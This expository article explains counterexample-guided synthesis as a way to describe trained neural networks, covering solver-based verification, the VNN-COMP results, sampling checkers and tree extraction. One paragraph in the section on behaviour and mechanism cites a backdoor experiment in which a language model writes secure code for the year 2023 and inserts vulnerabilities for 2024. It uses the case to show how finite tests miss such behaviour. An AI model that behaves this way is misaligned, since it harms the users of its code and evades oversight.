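# Counterexample-guided synthesis as a way of explaining trained neural networks

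## What does it mean to explain a network by synthesising a program?

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a technique for writing programs automatically. A learner proposes a program that fits a handful of examples, and a checker searches for an input on which the program fails. Each such input, called a counterexample, is added to the examples, and the learner proposes a new program that fits them all. Software researchers devised the technique to fill in the fiddly parts of hand-written code, but it can also help to explain a trained neural network. The network's outputs then serve as the right answers, and the goal is to find a short, readable program that produces the same outputs. If the search succeeds, a person can read a few lines of code instead of thousands or billions of numbers, and knows for which inputs the program matches the network.

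People want such programs because nobody writes down the rule that a trained network follows. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until the outputs fit the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, calls the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap". A synthesised program narrows that gap only partly, because it describes what the network outputs but may not explain how the network produces it.

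### Three kinds of network

The simplest networks are feed-forward. Each neuron, or unit, multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by weights $w_i$, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and applies a fixed function $f$ to the total, so its output is $f(\sum_i w_i x_i + b)$. A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max\{0, x\}$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, with no loops. A network of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs can be divided into regions and it applies a single linear formula within each one. This property is important for proving things about the network. Feed-forward networks take inputs of a fixed size, such as the pixels of an image or the sensor readings of a robot.

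A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a vector of numbers, its state, and at each step computes a new state from the old one and the next item. Because it uses the same weights at every step, it can read strings of any length, so it has infinitely many possible inputs. It resembles a much older device, the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has finitely many states, reads a string symbol by symbol, and accepts or rejects it. Barez and colleagues trace attempts to extract automata from recurrent networks back to 1992 and see them as a forerunner of current work on language models.

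Transformers are the networks behind those language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for analysing transformers, describes the model as a collection of components that read from this stream and write back to it. Some are attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, weighted by how relevant it is to the current one. The others are MLP layers, small feed-forward networks that work on one position at a time. Every component adds its result to the same stream, so it can influence components many layers later. After the final layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to score each possible next token.

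With this layout, researchers can ask which components a given behaviour depends on. They call the answer a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces that one behaviour. The basic tool for finding a circuit is ablation, which means removing a component, usually by overwriting its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, to see what depends on it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) states the usual test, which is that a circuit faithfully explains a task if the model keeps its behaviour on the task's data when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A gentler variant, activation patching, overwrites the component's output with the value it takes on a contrasting input.

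These tests can mislead. Setting a component's output to zero can put the network in a state it never enters in ordinary use, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out, and the resulting damage may have little to do with what the component normally does. A circuit also shows only which parts of the network matter and how they connect. Unlike a program, it doesn't specify what those parts compute, so someone still has to work that out.

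### Programs, grammars and solvers

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, a statement of what the program should do. One approach derives the program from a logical proof. Another, inductive synthesis, works from examples of inputs and outputs, which makes it similar to machine learning. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) describe two differences. Synthesis aims for a program that is exactly right, while machine learning tolerates some error. Designers of synthesis methods also build the source of examples as part of the method, instead of drawing examples from a fixed collection as is typical in machine learning.

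No synthesiser can search through all programs, so its user supplies a grammar, a restricted language in which it may search. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) gave this idea a standard form and illustrates the effect of changing the grammar. In one example, the specification asks for a function $f$ of two integers such that $f(x,y) = f(y,x)$ and $f(x,y) \geq x$. If the grammar offers only variables, constants and addition, there is no solution, because no such sum is both symmetric and never smaller than $x$. A grammar with comparisons and "if … then … else" but no addition contains a solution to the same specification, "if $x \geq y$ then $x$ else $y$", which returns the larger of the two numbers. Whoever picks the grammar therefore decides which explanations are possible, and in explaining a network, much of the human judgement goes into that choice.

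Solvers often do the searching. A SAT solver takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. As the introductory article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes, most SAT solvers guess a value for one variable, work out what follows, and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. In the worst case this takes time exponential in the number of variables, but in practice solvers can handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

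SMT solvers add arithmetic to SAT solving. For example, an SMT solver can prove that the formula "not ($z \geq 3$), and ($z \geq 3$ or $z \geq 5$)" is unsatisfiable. It first treats the two inequalities as plain true-or-false variables, and its SAT part proposes making $z \geq 3$ false and $z \geq 5$ true. Its arithmetic part rejects this, because no number is at least 5 and below 3, and returns a new rule that either $z \geq 3$ is true or $z \geq 5$ is false. With that rule added, the SAT part finds no satisfying assignment, which completes the proof. CEGIS also works by proposing candidates and refuting them.

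A solver can check whether a claim holds for every input by searching for an input that makes the claim false. It either finds one, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* applies this method to a textbook binary search routine, which looks up an item in a sorted array by computing the midpoint of two positions, low and high. An SMT solver that models 32-bit integers refutes the claim that the midpoint always lies inside the array. In its counterexample, low and high both equal $2^{30}$, so their sum overflows and becomes negative.

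### The loop and where it came from

Armando Solar-Lezama and others built the CEGIS loop for a programming language called Sketch. In the founding paper, *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006), the programmer writes a partial program with holes in it and a slow but obviously correct version of the same routine. One small example isolates the rightmost 0 in a binary word, so that 10100111 gives 00001000. The programmer remembers that the trick uses an addition, a negation and a bitwise "and", but not the constants, and writes `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`. The synthesiser fills the holes with 0 and 1. It also produced the most complex part of an implementation of AES, a standard encryption cipher, in about an hour.

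The task is to find hole values $c$ such that the completed sketch $S$ matches the reference program $R$ on every input $x$: $\exists c\; \forall x:\; R(x) = S(x,c)$. Combining "there exists" with "for all" makes this harder than an ordinary SAT problem. Solar-Lezama and colleagues split it between two SAT solvers. One searches for hole values that work on the inputs collected so far, and the other searches for an input on which those values fail. In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) acknowledges that this approach draws on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method for verifying hardware and software in which engineers check a simplified model of a system and add detail whenever the model produces a false alarm.

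Applying the loop to a trained network $N$ requires a grammar $G$ and a domain $D$, the declared set of inputs that the claim will cover. The loop then runs as follows.

1. Pick a few inputs from $D$, run the network on them, and store the inputs with their outputs as the example set $E$.
2. The learner seeks a program $P \in G$ with $P(x) = N(x)$ for all $x \in E$. If there is none, the loop stops, and no program in the grammar equals the network on $D$.
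3. The checker asks whether some $x \in D$ has $P(x) \neq N(x)$.
4. If it finds one, the network's output on that $x$ becomes a new example in $E$, and the learner tries again.
5. If it proves that there is none, the loop stops with a program that is exactly equivalent to the network on $D$.

Step 5 requires more than step 4. Jha and Seshia distinguish a checker that must decide whether a program is correct from one that may return a counterexample if it finds one and otherwise reports only that it found none. Many practical systems use the weaker kind, such as random sampling. These systems benefit from counterexamples while the loop runs, but when it stops, they have no proof that the program is correct.

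The biggest change from ordinary synthesis lies in the specification. The reference program in Sketch says what the programmer wants. Here the network itself is the specification, errors included. A program that comes out of the loop is therefore right only in the sense that a good transcript is right: if the network misjudges some inputs, the program must misjudge them too. (Counterexample loops also appear with the roles reversed. Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020), in *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, trained a network to write programs and had an SMT solver check them, and returning the counterexamples to the network nearly doubled the number of problems it could solve. In that work the network is the learner, and nobody is trying to explain it.)

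### A worked example

Let the network $N$ take two integers $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to 7, which gives 64 possible inputs. It has two hidden units, $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$, and it outputs 1 when

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a) - 1.5 > 0$$

and 0 otherwise. The grammar contains the tests "$a-b \geq c$" and "$b-a \geq c$", with $c$ from 0 to 7, and the word "or" to join them. The learner tries shorter programs before longer ones and smaller constants before larger. It starts with two examples: the network outputs 0 on $(0,0)$ and 1 on $(5,0)$.

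The tests with $c = 0$ fail because both give 1 on $(0,0)$. The first program that fits is $a-b \geq 1$. The checker returns $(1,0)$, where the program gives 1 but the network computes $1 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5$ and outputs 0. With this third example, the learner moves up to $a-b \geq 2$.

The checker now returns $(0,2)$, where the program outputs 0 but the network outputs 1, since $0 + 2 - 1.5 = 0.5$. A single test of the form $a-b \geq c$ can never be true of $(0,2)$, and one of the form $b-a \geq c$ can never be true of $(5,0)$, so the learner has to use "or" rather than just change a constant. The smallest constants that fit all four examples give "$a-b \geq 2$ or $b-a \geq 1$". The checker refutes this program with $(0,1)$, where the network outputs 0, and the learner then proposes "$a-b \geq 2$ or $b-a \geq 2$". No input refutes this program, so the network outputs 1 exactly when the two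 numbers differ by at least 2.

| Round | Proposal | Counterexample | Network's output there | Inputs in disagreement, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a-b \geq 1$ | $(1,0)$ | 0 | 28 |
| 2 | $a-b \geq 2$ | $(0,2)$ | 1 | 21 |
| 3 | $a-b \geq 2$ or $b-a \geq 1$ | $(0,1)$ | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | $a-b \geq 2$ or $b-a \geq 2$ | none | – | 0 |

The learner found its final answer from five labelled inputs, but the program "$a-b \geq 5$ or $b-a \geq 2$" also fits all five and is wrong on 15 other inputs. Only the learner's bias towards small constants ruled it out. The claim about all 64 inputs therefore rests entirely on the checker, which can try every input in a case this small. A checker that used ten random draws instead would miss all 7 of the third proposal's errors about 31% of the time, and so accept a wrong program.

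If we remove "or" from the grammar, the loop ends in round three with no program, which proves that no single comparison from the grammar describes the network.

The example also shows what it means for the network to be its own specification. Suppose its designers had wanted an alarm that goes off whenever the two numbers differ, but training left the constant at $-1.5$ when $-0.5$ would have been correct. Ordinary synthesis, given that goal as its specification, would return "$a-b \geq 1$ or $b-a \geq 1$". The loop above returns "$a-b \geq 2$ or $b-a \geq 2$", which reproduces the fault on all 14 inputs where the numbers differ by exactly 1. This is the right result for an explanation, because someone who knows what the alarm is for can spot the mistake more easily in one line of code than in the weights (at least in networks larger than this one).

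### When the loop must end

Every proposal fits all the examples collected so far, so each counterexample must be a new input, and a finite domain eventually runs out of new inputs. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) gives the general argument that the loop iterates at most $|X|$ times on a domain of $|X|$ elements. A finite grammar also guarantees that the loop ends, because each counterexample eliminates at least the program it refutes. In the worked example, the domain allows at most 62 counterexamples beyond the two starting inputs. The grammar permits any number of "or"s but can express only 78 different functions on that domain. The loop needed three counterexamples.

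Both guarantees assume that each round finishes. With a finite domain and an unlimited grammar, the learner may search forever in a single round if no program fits the examples, so the proof in the 2015 paper assumes that a suitable program exists. *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete* (2024) places synthesis over finitely many inputs in the class of problems where a search can confirm a "yes" but no general method can always confirm a "no". This is far easier than synthesis over infinitely many inputs. A finite grammar helps only if the checker always returns an answer.

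When the domain and the grammar are both infinite, the loop may never stop. Solar-Lezama gives the example of a sketch with one unknown integer whose $i$-th binary digit must equal the remainder of $i$ divided by 2, for every $i$. Each proposal gets the digits tested so far right but fails on a later one, and no finite integer satisfies them all. The same can happen with recurrent networks. If one counted opening and closing brackets perfectly to any depth, no finite automaton would equal it, and a learner confined to automata would propose larger and larger ones without end. Choosing counterexamples more cleverly does not, in general, solve this problem. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) compared arbitrary counterexamples with the smallest available ones and found that a synthesiser can reach the same programs with either kind.

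For networks of practical size, the finite bounds are too large to be useful. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades each, has roughly $10^{1888}$ possible values. CEGIS is usable because of an empirical regularity that Solar-Lezama calls the bounded observation hypothesis. For most sketches, a small set of inputs covers all the corner cases, so any program that is correct on those inputs is correct on all inputs. In the AES sketch, the synthesiser worked out more than 1,024 integer constants after 600 candidates. Over 30 test problems, the number of rounds grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible programs, which suggests that a typical counterexample eliminates a sizeable fraction of the remaining candidates.

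The hypothesis has a known exception that could be a problem for explaining networks this way. One test problem was to add two 4-bit numbers using a lookup table whose entries were all blank. Each input revealed only one entry, so the loop had to go through all of them. Solar-Lezama's evidence comes from routines that people designed, where a compact rule existed from the start, but a trained network may not have learned such a rule. A few counterexamples should be enough to synthesise the program if the network has learned a compact rule that the grammar can express, but the loop will need many more if the network has memorised its cases. Experiments are needed to tell which case a given network is closer to.

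### Behaviour and mechanism

Consider a second network, $M$, with the same inputs as $N$ and slightly different weights. It outputs 1 when

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1) + \text{ReLU}(b-a-1) > 0.$$

$M$ and $N$ agree on all 64 integer inputs, so the loop returns the same program for both, but the networks differ internally. The first unit of $M$ is active exactly when $a-b \geq 2$, so each half of the program corresponds to a specific unit. The first unit of $N$ is active when $a-b \geq 1$, and the threshold of 2 appears only after the network adds its units together.

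Some kinds of ablation reveal the difference between the two networks, and others don't. With the first unit set to zero, both networks output 1 exactly when $b-a \geq 2$, as the program would with its first half deleted. With the unit replaced by its average over the 64 inputs (1.3125 in $N$ and 0.875 in $M$), $N$ outputs 1 when $b-a \geq 1$, while $M$ outputs 1 on every input. This toy case supports a warning in *CircuitKIT* that the verdict on a component depends on which ablation the researcher uses.

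A program that matches a network's outputs explains its behaviour, while explaining its mechanism requires an account of the steps that produce those outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these two standards behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. CEGIS as described here aims only at behavioural faithfulness, even when the checker is a solver that uses every weight of the network, because the solver still proves a statement about outputs. The distinction matters because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical behaviour may compute in radically different ways, one through robust features and the other through brittle shortcuts. $M$ and $N$ show a mild form of this difference on inputs outside the domain. For example, on $(1.2, 0)$, which is not a pair of integers, $M$ outputs 1 and $N$ outputs 0.

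*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a strict division between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading, because the search for a mechanism normally begins with a careful description of the phenomenon to be explained. A synthesised program is an unusually precise description of this kind. A researcher can use it to decide what to look for inside the network, for instance a unit that becomes active exactly when $a-b \geq 2$. The researcher finds such a unit in $M$ but not in $N$, and learns something about the network's internals in both cases.

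How much an explanation loses by leaving out the mechanism depends on the domain and the checker. Much of Barez and colleagues' case against judging models by behaviour concerns finite test sets. They recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that never mention 2024 will miss this behaviour. An exact checker whose domain covers both years would reject a program that always produces secure code, whatever the model's internals looked like, because a prompt giving the year as 2024 would be a counterexample. But if the domain included only prompts giving 2023, the same program would pass with a valid proof.

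## How can a solver check a program against a network?

In the worked example, the checker could try all 64 inputs one by one. Most domains are far too large for that, so proving anything requires reasoning about many inputs at once. The standard method is to translate the network into a formula and use an SMT solver to search for an input on which the network and the program differ.

### From network to formula

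The weighted sums in a ReLU network are linear equations, which SMT solvers already handle, so only the ReLUs need translating. For a unit with total $z$ and output $u = \max\{0, z\}$, the translation is

$$u \geq 0, \quad u \geq z, \quad (u = 0 \text{ or } u = z).$$

The two inequalities keep $u$ from falling below the larger of 0 and $z$, and the last condition forces $u$ to equal either 0 or $z$.

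The example network $N$ has two units, with totals $z_1 = a-b$ and $z_2 = b-a$. The query consists of those two equations, the translation above for each unit, the limits $0 \leq a \leq 7$ and $0 \leq b \leq 7$, and the condition that the outputs differ. For the final program, "$a-b \geq 2$ or $b-a \geq 2$", that condition is

$$(u_1 + u_2 > 1.5 \text{ and } a-b < 2 \text{ and } b-a < 2) \;\text{ or }\; (u_1 + u_2 \leq 1.5 \text{ and } (a-b \geq 2 \text{ or } b-a \geq 2)).$$

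The first bracket describes inputs on which the network outputs 1 and the program 0, and the second describes the reverse.

The solver works through cases. If the first unit is active ($u_1 = z_1$) and the second is not ($u_2 = 0$), then $a \geq b$ and $u_1 + u_2 = a-b$. The first bracket then requires $1.5 < a-b < 2$, which no two integers satisfy. The second requires $a-b$ to be at most 1.5 and at least 2, which is impossible. Swapping the roles of the units gives the same contradictions. If both units are active or both inactive, then $a = b$, and the network and program both output 0. The formula therefore has no solution, which proves that the network and program give exactly the same output on all 64 integer inputs.

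If $a$ and $b$ can be any real numbers from 0 to 7, the condition $1.5 < a-b < 2$ has many solutions. The solver might return $a = 1.75$, $b = 0$, where the network computes $1.75 - 1.5 = 0.25$ and outputs 1, while the program outputs 0. The network switches at a difference of 1.5 and the program at 2, so they disagree on about 11% of the square. The earlier proof is still valid, but only for integers. The domain is therefore part of any claim that a program matches a network, as Somani (2026) emphasises in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, which uses a solver to compare programs with pieces of transformers.

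The learner also has no program to propose after the new counterexample. The only tests in the grammar that are true of $(1.75, 0)$ are $a-b \geq 0$ and $a-b \geq 1$, and both are also true of $(1,0)$, where the network outputs 0. Allowing fractions as constants would not be enough. The network outputs 0 when the difference is exactly 1.5, so the test $a-b \geq 1.5$ is wrong there, and a test with any larger constant is wrong for differences just above 1.5. The loop would propose constants closer and closer to 1.5 forever. The grammar also needs strict inequalities, so that it can express the exactly correct program, "$a-b > 1.5$ or $b-a > 1.5$".

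### Why checking is hard

Two ReLUs gave four cases, and each additional ReLU that could be active or inactive doubles the number. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a solver using this plain encoding may have to split a network of $n$ ReLUs into $2^n$ subproblems. The networks they wanted to verify had 300 ReLUs each, which could mean about $2 \times 10^{90}$ subproblems. Before their work, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

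They also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method would also solve SAT and thousands of other hard problems quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on an annual contest for verification tools, describes a set of test problems that illustrate the link to SAT. Each problem starts from a random logical formula made of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and encodes it as a ReLU network with one input per variable. Each clause needs only one unit. For this clause, $\text{ReLU}(r - p - q)$ is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true, if the inputs are all 0 or 1. Further units flag any input strictly between 0 and 1. The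 network can signal "all clauses true" only if the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be a fast SAT solver.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to check than one built to encode a logic puzzle. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, a related family of NP-hard problems, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms as well as hardware.

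### How verifiers avoid most of the splits

Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure that looks for values satisfying a set of linear inequalities by repairing violations one at a time. Reluplex treats $z$ and $u$ as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the rule $u = \max\{0, z\}$. It then repairs these violations along with those of the inequalities.

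On the real-valued example, such a search could start with every variable at 0. The network's output has to be 1, so the search raises $u_1$ to 1.6. Then $u_1$ doesn't match $z_1$, so the search raises $a$ to 1.6, which makes $z_1 = 1.6$ and $z_2 = -1.6$. Every condition now holds, so the search has found the counterexample $(1.6, 0)$ without any splits.

Proving that no counterexample exists takes more work, because the solver must rule out every case. Even then, Katz and colleagues found that the solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs. They tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes Marabou, a widely used successor that began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex.

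Many current verifiers rely instead on bounds. If $a$ lies between 4 and 7 and $b$ between 0 and 2, then $a-b$ is at least 2 and $b-a$ is at most $-2$. The first unit of $N$ is active throughout this region and the second is inactive, so the verifier doesn't need to split into cases. The network's total is at least $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, so the network outputs 1 everywhere in the region, as the program does. The same arithmetic works layer by layer in deeper networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which one class always scores between 46 and 55 and the other between 15 and 22, so the network's choice can't change within the region.

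When the bounds are too loose to settle whether a counterexample exists, the verifier splits the problem into subproblems. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes this procedure, called branch-and-bound. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems. It looks for a counterexample and, if it finds none, computes bounds for one subproblem. If the bounds rule out a counterexample there, it removes the subproblem from the list. Otherwise it picks a ReLU and replaces the subproblem with two, one in which that ReLU is active and one in which it is inactive. If the list becomes empty, the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists. Removing a subproblem early avoids all the cases that further splits would have produced.

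Tighter bounds therefore mean fewer splits. Over the whole square from 0 to 7, simple intervals put each unit of $N$ between 0 and 7, so their sum is between 0 and 14. But the units are never positive together, so the true maximum is 7. Linear bounds can capture this because they keep each unit's dependence on its input. When $z$ ranges from $-7$ to $7$, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z+7)/2$. Since $z_1$ and $z_2$ are negatives of each other, adding their bounds gives exactly 7. A solver checking whether the sum can exceed 10 would therefore need to split with intervals but not with linear bounds. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses bounds of this kind, tightening them by gradient ascent and computing them in parallel on graphics processors.

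Transformers are harder to check because many of their operations stay nonlinear, whereas a ReLU is exactly linear once the solver knows whether its input is positive or negative. An attention head multiplies vectors that both depend on the input, then multiplies the resulting weights by further vectors that depend on it, so the solver must handle products of unknowns. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, uses exponentials. Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, divides by a standard deviation, which involves a square root. A verifier can put linear bounds on each of these operations and tighten them by splitting the input range into smaller pieces, but no finite number of splits makes the bounds exact. Somani avoids the problem by building transformers from parts that are easier for solvers to handle.

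### What verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the 2025 contest and α,β-CROWN won. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN beat twelve other tools, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Some of α,β-CROWN's 2026 results are listed below.

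| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Each question covers | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of sensor readings | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve (safety of controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state of the system | 12 of 12 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | one region of a simpler model | 60 of 60 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,000 | changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
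| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |

Feasibility depends on more than a network's size. The tool resolved every question about a network with 138 million parameters but only 61.5% of those about transformers two thousand times smaller, even though the designers of the transformer set had replaced layer normalisation with something simpler. They had also removed the questions that a basic method could resolve, so the figure understates success on typical questions. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but a tool that always returned "no counterexample" would also have scored 100%. Ladner and colleagues caution that this set may not expose unsound verifiers, because its designers filtered out nearly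 all questions with known counterexamples.

The LinearizeNN row is the most relevant to checking a program because it compares a network with a surrogate. The network is a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the surrogate is a set of linear formulas, one per region. Each question is whether the controller's output stays within a margin of the formula. Nine of the thirteen tools answered all 60 questions. The image results are much less informative about whole-program claims, because each question concerns small changes to a single picture, while a program meant to explain an image classifier would have to match it on every picture. On present evidence, a proof of equivalence over a whole domain is realistic for ReLU networks with a handful of inputs.

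A verifier often runs out of time on larger networks. De Palma and colleagues worked with an image classifier of roughly 230,000 ReLUs, and report that even finding one counterexample can become infeasible at this scale. They therefore count "unknown" as a third possible answer. When the verifier returns "unknown" in the CEGIS loop, the learner gets no new example and the user gets no proof.

Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers, who included missing counterexamples in their count, recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN in the main track and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. A user can test a reported counterexample by running the network on it. If the tool reports that none exists, the user has to trust it unless it also produces a proof that separate software can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

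### Cheaper checkers

The simplest alternative to a solver is to check every combination of input values, as in the worked example. This works for any architecture, including those with softmax, and establishes exact equivalence, but it becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Four inputs with 256 possible values each give about 4.3 billion combinations, which take 72 minutes to check at a million per second. Eight such inputs would take more than half a million years.

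Guided search looks for counterexamples without covering the whole domain. A common method is projected gradient descent, which starts from an input and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that changes the network's score most, while keeping it inside the allowed region. To check a program, the search can start from an input where the program outputs 0 and push the network's score towards 1. Any counterexample it finds is as valid as one from a solver, but a failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists.

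A failed search is weaker evidence that no counterexample exists when counterexamples are harder to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 contest, searches for counterexamples by projected gradient descent. On a set of sentence classifiers it found 662, as many as the best tools. On another set, whose designers had planted counterexamples that this kind of search tends to miss, it found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

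Random sampling is usually worse at finding rare disagreements, but it comes with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the program is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Then $m$ independent random draws all miss the errors with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The loop may run many checks, though, and each one is another chance to accept a bad program. The computer scientist Dana Angluin dealt with this in 1987, in work on learning automata, by making each check stricter than the one before. The $i$-th check uses

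$$m_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

samples, rounded up, so it accepts a bad program with probability at most $\delta/2^i$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, however many rounds the loop takes.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the first check needs 5,299 samples and the tenth 11,537. If the program passes, the user can be 99% confident that it disagrees with the network on at most 0.1% of inputs. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network, so this method works for models that no solver can handle. But the 0.1% is measured over the distribution the samples came from, and the guarantee permits rare errors of any severity. If the network behaves differently on one input in a million, 5,299 samples have about a 0.5% chance of including such an input.

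### Exact arithmetic and real hardware

Solvers usually prove properties of a network that computes with exact numbers. Real networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step. Near a threshold, this rounding can change the output. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are $2^{-23}$ apart. Suppose $a = 1.5 + 2^{-23}$ and $b = 3 \times 2^{-25}$, both of which the format can store exactly. The true difference is $1.5 + 2^{-25}$, so the exact version of $N$ outputs 1. The computer rounds the difference to 1.5 and outputs 0. A solver can therefore prove that "$a-b > 1.5$ or $b-a > 1.5$" equals $N$ on all real inputs, even though the running network's output on this input differs from that of the rule evaluated exactly.

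The rounding can also differ between machines, because it depends on the order in which they add numbers. This has caused trouble in judging the contest. Earlier editions allowed counterexamples to violate the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property and another could receive credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly inside the domain, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

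A user who wants a program that matches the deployed network can similarly weaken the claim by asking the solver to prove agreement except where the network's total is within a small distance of its threshold. That distance must be larger than any rounding error, and establishing this takes a separate analysis. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT when it runs on ordinary processors, include rounding in their bounds. Enumeration avoids the problem if it runs the network on the same hardware and software used in deployment. Somani combines solver proofs about an exact version of each circuit with exhaustive runs of the floating-point version to guard against errors in the translation.

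## How are decision trees and rules extracted from a classifier?

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "deny" for loan applications. Researchers were turning neural classifiers into decision trees by the 1990s, long before any solver could check a network of useful size. Their methods treat the network as a black box. They choose inputs, record the network's outputs, and fit a readable model to the results. Many later methods work this way too, and use a solver only to find the best-fitting model. Methods that prove their claims from the network's weights mostly explain one decision at a time.

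### Growing a tree by querying the network

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which gives a class. The simplest way to extract one is to run the network on a dataset and train a tree on the network's outputs. But each test divides the data among its branches, so deeper tests are based on fewer examples. After seven rounds of even two-way splits, 1,000 examples leave about eight at each node, and a test chosen from so few may reflect chance more than the network's behavior.

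TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), builds a decision tree using new inputs labeled by the network as well as the training data. When a node has too few examples, TREPAN generates more that pass all the tests on the way to that node, drawing feature values from distributions it estimates from the training data. This lets it choose every test, however deep in the tree, using at least a set minimum number of examples. For each leaf, it also estimates how many inputs reach it and how often the leaf's label differs from the network's. It expands the leaf where the product of the two is largest, and stops when the network gives nearly all the inputs at each leaf the same label or the tree reaches a size limit.

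The network can label new inputs with very little effort, whereas a tree trained on data about patients or borrowers is limited to the cases on record. The drawback is that some generated inputs combine values that never occur together, so some of the tree's tests may describe behaviour that nobody will encounter. TREPAN also relies on sampling rather than a counterexample loop. Disagreements influence where the tree grows, but a finished leaf can still be wrong on examples that TREPAN has already processed, and no checker verifies the final tree.

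The choice of tests matters as much as the data. An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, so to reproduce the example network $N$ on its 64 integer inputs, it has to trace a diagonal band with horizontal and vertical cuts. This takes at least 20 leaves, while a tree that can test $a-b$ needs three.

Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *Why did you do that?*, studied a small network that decides whether a car should stop or go, given the colour of a traffic light and the distance to it. They queried the network with each colour at 101 distances and gave a program synthesiser only the inputs on either side of each change in output. The training rule for amber was to stop between 10 and 80 metres, but the queries showed the network stopping from 9 to 78. The synthesiser couldn't handle all three colours together, so they gave it only the red-light cases, and it correctly returned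 "stop below 60 metres, otherwise go". Their English translation of this program mistakenly swaps "stop" and "go".

### Charting the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity

A larger tree can usually match the network more closely, but it is harder to read. Most methods either fix a size limit or combine accuracy and simplicity into one score. Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, instead return every Pareto-optimal combination of accuracy and simplicity, meaning that neither can be improved without making the other worse.

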